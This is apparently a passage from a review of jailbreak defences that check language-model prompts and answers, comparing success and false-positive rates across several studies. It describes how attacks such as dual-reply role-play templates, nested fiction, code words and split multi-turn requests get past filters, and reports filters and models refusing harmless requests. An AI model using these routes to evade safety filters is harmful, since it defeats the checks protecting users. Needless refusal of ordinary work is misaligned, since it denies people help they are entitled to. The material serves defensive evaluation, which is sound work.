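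Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared their own defence, AutoDefense, with several others. They took 390 questions from 13 forbidden categories, such as illegal activity and hate speech, and collected five answers to each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,950 in all. Their attack told the model to avoid words common in refusals and to begin with a phrase of agreement. They used a keyword list to discard clear refusals and had GPT-4 score the remaining answers for harm.

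They also tested the defence on Vicuna 13B with AIM, a role-play template from a public website. The equation above gives the share of successful attacks that LLM Self Defense must have caught:

| Target model | ASR without a defence | ASR with LLM Self Defense | Share caught | ASR if the filter had caught 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.74% | 43.64% | 22% | 1.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.87% | 52.31% | 19% | 1.3% |

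LLM Self Defense reduced the number of GPT-3.5 answers that counted as jailbreaks from about 1,087 of 1,950 to about 851, so it stopped about 236 harmful answers. At the rate Phute and colleagues reported, it would have stopped about 1,065.

The difference is far too large to be chance. The choice of target model probably doesn't explain it either, because the filters in the first study caught at least 96% of GPT-3.5's harmful answers, while the filter in the second caught only 22%. Results were similar across two attacks and two target models, which suggests that the cause is something those tests had in common, such as the questions, the judge or the filter.

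### Why the two results differ

Zeng and colleagues do not specify which filter model they used for LLM Self Defense in their comparison, or what question they asked it. They describe LLM Self Defense only as a similar method that filters responses, and the setup guide in the *AutoDefense* code repository covers only their own defence. They name Llama 2 13B as the filter model for AutoDefense. It would have been a natural choice for LLM Self Defense too, but they do not say whether they used it.

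The order of question and text is unlikely to be the cause, because changing it in the original test moved the true positive rate by at most two percentage points.

The rest of the wording could matter much more. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version of their defence that uses one filter model, similar to LLM Self Defense. Its instructions include OpenAI's usage policy and a worked example. Before judging the answer, the model must analyse the intention behind it and guess what prompts could have produced it. With Llama 2 13B as the filter model, this version cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 to 9.44% and caught about 83% of the harmful answers.

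Zeng and colleagues credit the step-by-step analysis for this improvement. Their comparison cannot isolate its effect, because the instructions also included a policy and an example, and the filter model may have been different. But the result shows that a single general-purpose model can recognise most of these answers as violations, so the premise of LLM Self Defense is stronger than the 22% suggests. The failure was in one particular set-up, whose question and filter model Zeng and colleagues do not describe.

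The policy may have mattered because the two studies defined harm differently. Phute and colleagues rely on the model's ordinary understanding of "harmful". The judge in Zeng's test applies OpenAI's usage policy, and its instructions state in advance that the model should not have complied with the request. One of Zeng's examples of a harmful prompt asks which stocks to buy for maximum returns, and the answer names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla. A filter could reasonably call this answer harmless, but Zeng and colleagues count that as a failure of the defence.

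A definition of harm that includes stock tips would lower the measured performance of any filter that uses the everyday meaning, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the plain question catches 98% of the answers that are harmful in the everyday sense and none of the others. Zeng's result on GPT-3.5 would then mean that only about 22% of the answers counted as jailbreaks were harmful in that sense. That seems low for a set of questions that also covers illegal activity and hate speech, but it is possible, because the attack may have worked best on the milder questions. OpenAI's own moderation service caught fewer than 4% of the same answers, which would fit a set with little overt abuse or violence.

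A weak filter model could also have contributed. Zeng tested the one-model version with nine filter models. The worst, Vicuna 33B, caught about half of the harmful answers, leaving an attack success rate of 28.31% on GPT-3.5. With detailed instructions, this weak model still caught more than twice the share that LLM Self Defense caught in the comparison. If LLM Self Defense ran on a weak model, its plain question probably made its result worse.

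Unclear replies are another possible explanation. Phute and colleagues could sort them by hand, but Zeng and colleagues had 1,950 answers and probably used an automatic rule. If that rule treated every unclear reply as a "no", it would have missed harmful answers. Zeng and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

The evidence best supports two causes together, the plain wording of the question and a broader definition of harm. To separate them, someone could run the original question on Zeng's answers with a named filter model and have people mark which answers are harmful in the everyday sense. Until then, 98% is best read as a result for explicit harm under favourable conditions, and 22% as a result for an unspecified filter on violations of a company's policy. Zeng and colleagues also had a competing defence to promote, and their comparison gives no false positive rate for LLM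 Self Defense. That rate matters because a filter that rarely flags anything would miss many harmful answers but would also rarely block harmless ones.

### Stronger filter models

The SelfDefend experiments give a clearer picture of how much the filter model and its question can matter. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried two questions on the same 1,000 human-written jailbreak prompts. The direct question asks which part of the prompt might violate the model's safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak it. The intent question has the model summarise what the user wants before it decides, and includes two worked examples. The filters let through the following shares of the jailbreak prompts:

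| Filter model | Direct question | Intent question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |

With the direct question, GPT-4 caught almost everything while GPT-3.5 caught almost nothing. With the intent question, GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4. The same change of question also cut the share of PAIR attacks that GPT-3.5 let through from 77% to 37%. A poor result with one filter model and one question is therefore weak evidence of how another combination would perform.

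These filters checked prompts, so the percentages do not apply to LLM Self Defense, which checks answers. A jailbreak prompt contains instructions meant to control any model that reads it, and GPT-3.5 may have followed some of them instead of assessing them. Answers usually contain no such instructions, unless the attacker gets the target model to write some for the filter. The direct question also mentions jailbreaking, so a filter can flag a familiar role-play template, which an answer would not contain, without assessing the user's request.

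In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) use existing models, without further training, to evaluate both the inputs and the outputs of a target model. They report that this reduced attack success on open and closed models by more than the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 or common moderation services did. Zeng and colleagues, however, found that the first Llama Guard left fewer successful attacks than LLM Self Defense. Whether general-purpose models do better than specialised classifiers at this task therefore depends on the set-up.

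The name "self defense" now covers several set-ups. In the source code of PandaGuard, a jailbreak-testing toolkit, the self-defense module has a judge score each answer and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if the score reaches a threshold. Phute and colleagues used a yes-or-no question, which has no threshold to adjust. Lowering PandaGuard's threshold can catch more harmful answers but also block more harmless ones, so two tests of "self defense" can give very different results even with the same filter model.

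## AutoDefense: several models judging one answer

AutoDefense, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, also checks the target model's finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if the answer seems harmful. Its full version splits the check among three filter models. Its simplest version uses one model and caught about 83% of harmful answers in the comparison with LLM Self Defense.

AutoDefense, like LLM Self Defense, assumes that a harmful answer can be recognized as harmful whatever the prompt looked like. It also assumes that a small model judges better when it handles only part of the task. Zeng and colleagues wanted cheap open models such as Llama 2 13B to protect larger ones, but small models tend to skip steps when a single prompt asks for several.

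### From answer to verdict

AutoDefense first puts the answer into a template that states the goals of the defence and includes OpenAI's usage policy. The check then has three steps:

1. Infer the intention behind the answer.
2. Infer which plain requests, without any jailbreak, could have produced it.
3. Use both results to decide whether the answer is valid or invalid.

The user gets the original answer if it is valid and a fixed refusal if it is not.

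Suppose the target model has explained how to make fake identity papers. The first step might identify the text as helping someone commit fraud, and the second might produce the question "How do I make a fake ID?" Safety training has taught the filter model to refuse such questions, and Zeng and colleagues expect the reconstructed one to trigger the same reaction.

The filter models never receive the user's prompt, because a jailbreak that worked on the target model might work on them too. The second step is meant to recover the useful part of the prompt, the request itself, from the answer. This is often possible because a jailbreak consists mostly of instructions about how to answer, and the answer usually shows the subject of the request.

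An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and a worked example. In the one-agent form, one agent does all three steps in a single reply. In the two-agent form, an analyser does the first two steps and a second agent gives the verdict. In the three-agent form, each step has its own agent. Zeng calls the last agent the judge, but it is part of the defence and separate from the judge that scores the attack.

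The two-agent and three-agent versions also have a coordinator, which passes messages between the agents in a fixed order. It reminds each agent of its role and tells it how to begin its reply. An agent can read the earlier agents' messages but not their instructions.

### What the extra agents added

The main test used the same 390 questions and 1,950 GPT-3.5 answers as the comparison with LLM Self Defense, obtained with a hand-written attack that combined two known techniques. Llama 2 13B was the filter model for AutoDefense. The last column is the share of successful attacks that each defence stopped, calculated from the success rates:

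| Defence | ASR | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.74% | |
| Llama Guard, answer only | 29.44% | 47% |
| Self-Reminder | 22.31% | 60% |
| Llama Guard, prompt and answer | 21.28% | 62% |
| AutoDefense, one agent | 9.44% | 83% |
| AutoDefense, three agents | 7.95% | 86% |

The one-agent form lowered the success rate by 46.3 percentage points. Using three agents lowered it by another 1.5 points, or about 29 of the 1,950 answers. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the policy, the worked example and the step-by-step reasoning, which the one-agent form already has.

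Zeng and colleagues illustrate the advantage of three agents with the question about which stocks to buy. With one agent, Llama 2 classified the list of five stocks as helpful and let it through. With three, it generated a longer analysis and blocked the list as unlicensed investment advice, which it classified as illegal. Zeng and colleagues count this as a success, although the answer was arguably harmless.

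In further tests, the number of agents made little difference. When the AIM role-play attack targeted Vicuna 13B, its success rate fell from 64.87% to between 5.2% and 5.5% with one, two or three agents. When the original attack targeted Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, its success rate fell from 40.77% to 10.31% with one agent and 9.84% with three. This half-point difference is smaller than the reported spread of 1.48 points around the one-agent result. On GPT-3.5, three agents also reduced the success rate of DeepInception, which sets the request inside nested fictional scenes, from 36% to 2%.

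These results support the first premise for several fluent attacks but are less convincing evidence for the second, that small models do better when the work is divided.

### More agents can let more harm through

Zeng and colleagues repeated the main test with nine filter models. They also ran each one on 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the dataset used to train Alpaca, to count how many harmless answers it blocked:

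| Filter model | ASR, one agent | ASR, three agents | FPR, one agent | FPR, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
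| Vicuna 7B | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna 13B | 26.00% | 26.15% | 2.88% | 0.38% |
| Vicuna 33B | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

Going from one agent to three reduced both the share of harmful answers let through and the share of harmless answers blocked for only two filter models, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 33B. For the other seven, one rate improved and the other got worse. With three agents, GPT-3.5 blocked far fewer harmless answers but let through nearly twice as many harmful ones. Llama 2 7B let through fewer harmful answers but blocked more of the harmless ones, more than a third in total.

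For most of these models, dividing the work made the filter more lenient or stricter, but not clearly better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. A developer can often get a similar trade-off with less computation by rewording the question or moving a threshold.

The main result used Llama 2 13B, one of the two models that improved on both rates. Its three agents had an attack success rate of 7.95% and an FPR of 6.76%, which means they would block about one ordinary answer in 15. A single GPT-3.5 agent did better on both, with a success rate of 7.44% and an FPR of 4.44%.

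Zeng and colleagues summarise this version's performance as an accuracy of 92.91%. The published accuracies fit a weighted average,

$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = 0.28\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}) + 0.72\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}),$$

which is what one gets if the test set contains 1,950 answers to attacks and 5,000 harmless answers. A system with no defence has an ASR of 55.74% and an FPR of zero, so by the same formula its accuracy would be about 84%. Three agents running Llama 2 7B scored 72.27%, worse than no defence on this measure.

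To reduce those false alarms, Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard as a fourth agent. Llama Guard is trained to read a prompt together with an answer, so they paired the answer with each request that the prompt analyser had inferred. If Llama Guard found none of the pairs unsafe, it reported the answer as safe, and the last agent took this into account. The FPR fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, while the attack success rate rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. A single Llama 2 7B agent did worse, with a similar attack success rate but an FPR of 17.16%. But three agents running Llama 2 13B without Llama Guard had almost the same FPR and let fewer attacks through.

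The choice of filter model matters at least as much as the number of agents. Vicuna, which has weaker safety training, let through many answers that Llama 2 caught. In one example, Vicuna 13B detected no harmful intent in GPT-3.5's jokes mocking a Muslim man in a wheelchair. Zeng and colleagues report that some answers about sex and gambling got past Llama 2 13B too.

Extra agents add delay too. On one H100 graphics processor, the check averaged 2.81 seconds with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. Zeng and colleagues say the one-agent form is faster partly because it skips reasoning, and they consider the added time acceptable. As with LLM Self Defense, the user sees nothing until the check finishes.

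### The 2025 retest

*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 as both the target and the filter model. It used the original attack and two templates from a public collection, BetterDan and JB, and collected 390 answers for each. GPT-4.1 then read each prompt and answer to decide whether the answer was harmful.

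Their labels are the reverse of the usual ones. They count an acceptable answer as "positive", so their "false positives" are harmful answers that the defence let through. In the usual terms, the results were:

| Attack | Agents | Harmful answers let through | ASR with the defence | Acceptable answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 1.3% | 27 of 200 |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 9.2% | 7 of 200 |
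| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 10.5% | 2 of 200 |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 1.3% | 200 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 7.4% | 26 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 7.9% | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 1.5% | 110 of 175 |
| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 21.0% | 40 of 175 |
| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 35.6% | 19 of 175 |

For every attack, the defense let more harmful answers through and blocked fewer acceptable ones as agents were added. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-3.5. On the original attack, three agents stopped 75% of the harmful answers in the first study and 78% in the second.

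AutoDefense claims in its abstract that multi-agent systems "enhance resistance to jailbreaks, especially by reducing false negatives". But because the labels are reversed, those false negatives are acceptable answers that the defence blocked. Three agents were safer than no defence, but less safe than one agent on all three attacks. The paper acknowledges this in its discussion and recommends more agents only when the drop in wrongly blocked answers outweighs the extra harmful answers let through.

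The one-agent form in this retest also differs from Zeng's reasoning version. The model has to give a verdict of valid or invalid before it explains its reasoning. Its instructions include a worked example but don't tell it to infer the intention or the original prompt. With these instructions, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful answers to the original attack, more than any AutoDefense configuration that used GPT-3.5 in the first study. Catching this kind of answer therefore doesn't require step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning may even make the filter more lenient, since a model that has to describe an intention can settle on an innocent one.

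The one-agent filter blocked 200 of the 274 acceptable BetterDan answers, but this is not enough to conclude that it is unusable. Many of those answers were probably refusals, since they responded to jailbreak prompts on forbidden questions, and a user loses nothing when one refusal replaces another. Wit and Pang compare these errors with Zeng's false positive rate, which comes from ordinary instructions. Wit and Pang's retest included no such instructions, so it did not measure how often any of the three forms would block an ordinary user.

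The JB attack did best because its template makes the model reply twice, first as itself and then as a character with no restrictions. The first reply is often a polite refusal, and the second complies. Filters often accepted the whole answer because it contained a refusal. In one case, the character offered a phishing link for breaking into an email account, and the three-agent version of AutoDefense let the answer through.

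However, some of the 139 missed answers contain little useful help. In one, the model refuses to explain how to get around consent rules for collecting personal data, and the character then offers only to help find resources on the subject. Another describes counterfeiting only in general terms and repeats that it is a serious crime. GPT-4.1 labeled both as harmful. Wit and Pang acknowledge that a language model's labels are unreliable in such cases, so 35.6% probably overstates how much useful help got past the three agents.

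### Newer models and attacks

Both AutoDefense studies relied mainly on hand-written templates. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2025) tested AutoDefense as one of several baselines for its own defence, using saved prompts from PAIR and the genetic version of AutoDAN. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, three-agent AutoDefense cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 13% and AutoDAN's from 48% to zero. It also cut the success rate of malware requests from 91% to 5%.

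That is good evidence that checking answers works against fluent attacks, which perplexity filtering and SmoothLLM often miss. But the prompts were originally selected because they got past Llama 3.1 8B, so neither attack was adapted to AutoDefense. A model with only half a billion parameters may also write clumsier harmful answers than a stronger model would, making them easier to recognise.

In the same test, AutoDefense refused between 0% and 8% of harmless questions from four sets on science and everyday reasoning, while the undefended model refused none. Goren and colleagues got these rates after telling the agents not to call an answer harmful merely because they lacked context, since the original instructions led to too many refusals. By their count, AutoDefense needs 20 additional model calls per prompt, compared with two for LLM Self Defense and ten for SmoothLLM.

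The newest test is by Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. It covers three target models and four attacks. Besides DeepInception, they used CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task, ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and nests it in another task, and FlipAttack, which reverses the text. GPT-4o mini scored the answers. Each cell gives the success rate without a defence and then with AutoDefense:

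| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6% → 8.3% | 28.0% → 18.2% | 25.7% → 5.1% |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0% → 18.3% | 58.0% → 15.6% | 5.1% → 3.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0% → 10.2% | 20.7% → 9.5% | 28.5% → 4.0% |
| FlipAttack | 30.4% → 18.0% | 45.0% → 16.8% | 10.3% → 8.5% |

AutoDefense lowered the success rate in all twelve cases, but the share of successful attacks it stopped ranged from 17% to 86%. In the original study, it stopped 86% in the main test and about 94% for DeepInception. The share varied widely even with the same target model. On Gemini, AutoDefense stopped 86% of ReNeLLM's successful attacks but only 17% of FlipAttack's. If the attack affected only the prompt, as Zeng and colleagues argue, the share stopped should depend little on which attack produced the answer.

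Hu and Hooi were promoting a rival defence, and some of their figures for AutoDefense are noisy. With AutoDefense, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 60.8% to 61.3%. A filter that only passes or blocks answers cannot correct them, so the rise must come from random variation or a difference in the implementation. Gemini's scores on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems both fell by about three points, which would be a serious drawback if the filter really blocked that many correct answers.

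### Harm spread over several answers

AutoDefense judges one answer at a time, so it can miss a harmful task split into harmless requests. Someone preparing a fraud could ask how a bank lays out its letters, then for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, then for a simple web form. Each answer is harmless, and many ordinary people ask for the same things. A filter model would infer an innocent intention from each answer and reconstruct an innocent request. Extra agents would not help because none of them has the other answers.

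*TwinGate* (2026) calls such attacks decompositional jailbreaks. Unlike a role-play or a suffix, they can succeed without the target model breaking its rules in any single answer. AutoDefense's first premise therefore fails even if the filter model judges every answer correctly.

*Breaking the Assumptions* reports a mean attack success rate of 42.10% on six models when each request was split over four turns, compared with 13.33% when it was sent as a single prompt. Four of the models refused all the single prompts, but each gave in during some of the four-turn conversations. The paper did not test AutoDefense. The last answer in some of those conversations may have been openly harmful, and a filter on answers could catch it, so 42.10% is not an estimate of how often such attacks would get past AutoDefense.

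Even a defense that judges the whole conversation can miss an attack if the attacker sends its parts from different accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines how well an ideal defender could do when it can link only some of the requests. The defender can treat new groups of requests with more suspicion if attacks arrive in new groups and ordinary requests arrive in familiar ones. But when ordinary requests also arrive in new groups that look the same as attacks, any extra protection blocks more ordinary users. Merging requests from unrelated people does not solve the problem, because their harmless questions can look like an attack when combined.

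### Answers that need their question

Some harmful answers are complete but look harmless without the prompt. "Yes, about twice that much" could be advice about salt in a soup or about an overdose. Chatbot researchers knew of this problem before jailbreaks became common, and *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) compares classifiers given the preceding message with classifiers given only the answer.

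An attacker can create such answers deliberately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the prompt tells the model to refer to chemicals by innocent names, such as food flavourings, or to answer in riddles. A classifier that reads only the answer may take it for an ordinary recipe or poem. AutoDefense's second step would probably not recover the real request either. The answer contains the code words but not their meanings, so the filter model might infer that someone asked for a recipe.

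Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much it helps to read the prompt and answer together. Their older system used one trained classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced this design, with a prompt classifier trained to block attempts to set up a code, which partly made up for the answer classifier's missing context. The newer system used a single classifier that read the answer in the context of the prompt.

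People paid to attack the older system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, while those attacking the newer one found two in 226,000. The newer system had about half as many per query but cost about 50% more. The difference in rates may be due to chance, because at the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The newer system also used a larger model to read the answers, so the missing prompt may not account for the whole difference.

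Disguising the answer can also make it less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, using difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive wrong instructions. Neither attack used a code that only the prompt explains, so such a code could affect accuracy differently.

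Including the prompt also helped in Zeng's own results, where Llama Guard stopped 47% of the successful attacks when it read only the answer and 62% when it also read the prompt. The judge in that study also had the plain harmful question, without the jailbreak, while AutoDefense had to infer it. Some of AutoDefense's recorded failures may therefore be answers that were harmful only as replies to that question.

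If the filter model sees the prompt, the jailbreak could mislead it, which is the danger Zeng and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the SelfDefend experiments, GPT-3.5 let through nearly every jailbreak prompt when the question it was given was poorly chosen. A classifier trained on prompt-and-answer pairs may resist the instructions in a jailbreak better than a general-purpose model. A developer who uses a general-purpose model as the filter has to choose between the risk that the prompt misleads it and the risk that the answer makes no sense without the prompt.

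Some answers are ambiguous even when the judge sees the question. One answer in the 2025 retest lists programming languages that people use to write malware. All three forms of AutoDefense classified it as educational, while GPT-4.1, which was given the prompt, classified it as harmful. The question was only which languages are common, so a person could reasonably classify the answer either way. Wit and Pang suggest having several people label such answers against a clearly defined policy.

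A check on the final answer can also come too late if the target model can send emails, run programs or save notes to its memory, because the harm may happen before it writes an answer. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of defences for such systems, points out that output filters cannot reliably detect or reverse those earlier actions. For example, AutoDefense could block the message reporting that an email had been sent, but the recipient would still have the email.

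## The defences compared on the same attacks

No study appears to test perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense on the same attacks. Direct comparisons exist mainly for the first two, which researchers often test together. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) covers 20 attacks and nine defences, including the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM but not the other two. The August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, covers only defences that act on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues compared LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense, which both check answers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assembled 29 defences in *TeleAI-Safety*, including all of these except AutoDefense.

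### Suffix attacks and fluent attacks side by side

The most recent of these comparisons is the one that Lin and colleagues published in May 2026 with their own defence. They ran three attacks on undefended models, using requests from AdvBench, and then sent the saved prompts to the same models with each defence in place. The third attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, is a successor to Liu's AutoDAN that combines several jailbreak strategies. The attack success rates were:

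| Target model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 95.2% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | PAIR | 98% | 96% | 52% |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% | 80% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 49.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | PAIR | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 19.4% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PAIR | 32% | 32% | 24% |
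| Qwen2.5 7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 56% | 42% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 64% | 64% | 56% |

The perplexity filter stopped every GCG prompt but almost no fluent ones. Its two-point effect on PAIR with Vicuna probably comes from a single prompt, since all the PAIR figures are even numbers, as they would be in a test of 50 requests. SmoothLLM reduced the success of every attack. It stopped between a quarter and a half of the PAIR attacks that succeeded without a defence, and between 12% and 35% of the AutoDAN-Turbo ones.

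SmoothLLM did much worse against GCG on Qwen2.5, the newest of the open models, than on the other two. It stopped 91% of the successful GCG attacks on Vicuna but only 38% on Qwen. Lin and colleagues ran a side experiment that hints at the reason. GCG succeeded 10.3% of the time on Qwen when they altered characters and words without repairing them, and 1.0% when they also repaired each copy. Perhaps the damaged text made Qwen less likely to recognise that it should refuse the request. The repair step may also have removed what was left of the suffix, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

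*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern two years earlier. It used 100 harmful requests, about half of them new, and had Llama 3 70B judge the answers. On Vicuna 13B, GCG's success rate fell from 80% to 3% with the perplexity filter and to 4% with SmoothLLM. PAIR's success rate stayed at 69% with the filter and fell to 55% with SmoothLLM.

They also tested a suffix attack that doesn't fit the pattern. It puts the request into a long template that people had refined by hand, then adds a suffix that a program finds by random search:

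| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 89% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 70% | 56% |

The perplexity filter probably missed most of these prompts because the long readable template lowered their average perplexity. SmoothLLM's results depend on how much the attack relies on its suffix, which random character changes destroy. The attack seems to need the suffix on Llama 2, but the template may be enough by itself on Vicuna. AIM, a role-play template with no suffix, succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2.

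The 68% on Vicuna in *JailbreakBench*, which Robey co-wrote, also casts doubt on Robey and colleagues' near-zero result for random search. It is much closer to the 57.3% that Ji and colleagues measured.

*SecurityLingua* (2025) reports twelve success rates for the perplexity filter against the same four kinds of attack. Eleven exactly match the *JailbreakBench* figures for Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other differs by one point. This suggests that both studies used the same saved prompts, so the later one adds little independent evidence.

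The perplexity filter lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 71% to 17% in *JailbreakBench* and from 56% to 42% in Lin's table. Robey and colleagues also found this puzzling effect. The filter may have blocked some unusual prompts. GPT-3.5 may also have refused prompts that it had answered when the attack first ran. The final success rate doesn't show whether the filter blocked a prompt or the model refused it.

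### How many attacks get past the defence itself

Wang and colleagues measured the two separately. For each defence they report the usual attack success rate and also the share of attacks that the defence let through. If a successful attack must first pass the defence, the two are related by

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[\text{pass}] \times \Pr[\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{pass}].$$

A defence in front of the model controls the first factor, and the target model's own training largely determines the second.

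The October 2025 version of the study covers nine attacks on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. The attacks include Liu's version of AutoDAN, TAP (the tree-searching variant of PAIR), 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared online, and X-Teaming, in which language models cooperate to plan and carry out a conversation over several turns. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

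| Attack | Target model | ASR, no defence | Passed filter | ASR with filter | Passed SmoothLLM | ASR with SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama 3 | 13% | 62% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG | Vicuna | 89% | 4% | 3% | 27% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 3 | 2% | 100% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 66% | 100% | 66% | 97% | 52% |
| Hand-written | Llama 3 | 7.8% | 100% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 11.5% |
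| Hand-written | Vicuna | 47.4% | 100% | 47.4% | 79.4% | 40.2% |
| TAP | Llama 3 | 13% | 100% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| TAP | Vicuna | 53% | 100% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| X-Teaming | Llama 3 | 91% | 100% | 96% | 91% | 85% |
| X-Teaming | Vicuna | 96% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

A low attack success rate can be due to the target model rather than the defence. The perplexity filter let every AutoDAN prompt through, but AutoDAN succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama 3 because the model itself refused nearly all of them. Vicuna, behind the same filter, gave harmful answers to 66% of requests.

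Wang and colleagues generated the AutoDAN prompts separately for each model, so some of that difference could come from the prompts. Both models received the same 1,000 hand-written prompts, so any difference there comes from the model. All of these prompts passed the filter, and they succeeded 7.8% of the time on Llama 3 and 47.4% on Vicuna.

Chao and colleagues paired each of their harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. PAIR and AIM never succeeded on Llama 2 in their test, but without any defence the model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. A low ASR on Llama 2 may therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse requests on sensitive subjects, even harmless ones.

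Newer models vary just as much in how often attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues ran PAIR on closed models with no added defence and report success rates of 61% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% on GPT-5 and 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies may already run their own filters around these models, and Chen and colleagues think moderation systems explain part of the low rates. An extra defence could have lowered PAIR's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by at most one percentage point.

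The share of prompts that pass is harder to interpret for SmoothLLM than for the perplexity filter. The filter doesn't use the target model's answers, but SmoothLLM takes a vote over them, so it looks stricter on a model that refuses more. Of the same 1,000 hand-written prompts, 26.1% passed SmoothLLM on Llama 3 and 79.4% on Vicuna. Most of that gap must come from the two models' refusals. A defence that checks finished answers has the same problem, because a refusal leaves no harmful answer to catch.

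SmoothLLM can also lower the success rate of attacks it doesn't block. DrAttack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments for the model to put back together. On Vicuna, 97% of DrAttack prompts passed SmoothLLM, but the success rate fell from 78% to 41%, probably because the misspelled copies led to vaguer or partly wrong answers, which no longer earned the top score for harm. The misspellings may hinder attackers, but they also make answers worse for ordinary users.

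On Llama 3, SmoothLLM increased harmful answers to the hand-written prompts from 78 to 115 per 1,000 prompts. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Safety training may not cover damaged text well, as Jain and colleagues' test with split words also suggested.

### The four defences in one table

The table below gives each attack's success rate without the defence and then with it. The perplexity-filter and SmoothLLM figures come from Wang and colleagues, except those for PAIR, which come from Lin and colleagues. The 2024 figures for LLM Self Defense and AutoDefense come from Zeng and colleagues, and the 2025 figures for AutoDefense come from Goren and colleagues.

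| Attack | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | LLM Self Defense | AutoDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack (GCG) | 89% → 3%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 13% → 10%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | 89% → 14%, Vicuna 13B, 2025; 13% → 2%, Llama 3 8B, 2025 | not tested | not tested |
| PAIR | 98% → 96%, Vicuna 7B, 2026; 32% → 32%, Qwen2.5 7B, 2026 | 98% → 52%, Vicuna 7B, 2026; 32% → 24%, Qwen2.5 7B, 2026 | not tested | 51% → 13%, Qwen2.5 0.5B, 2025 |
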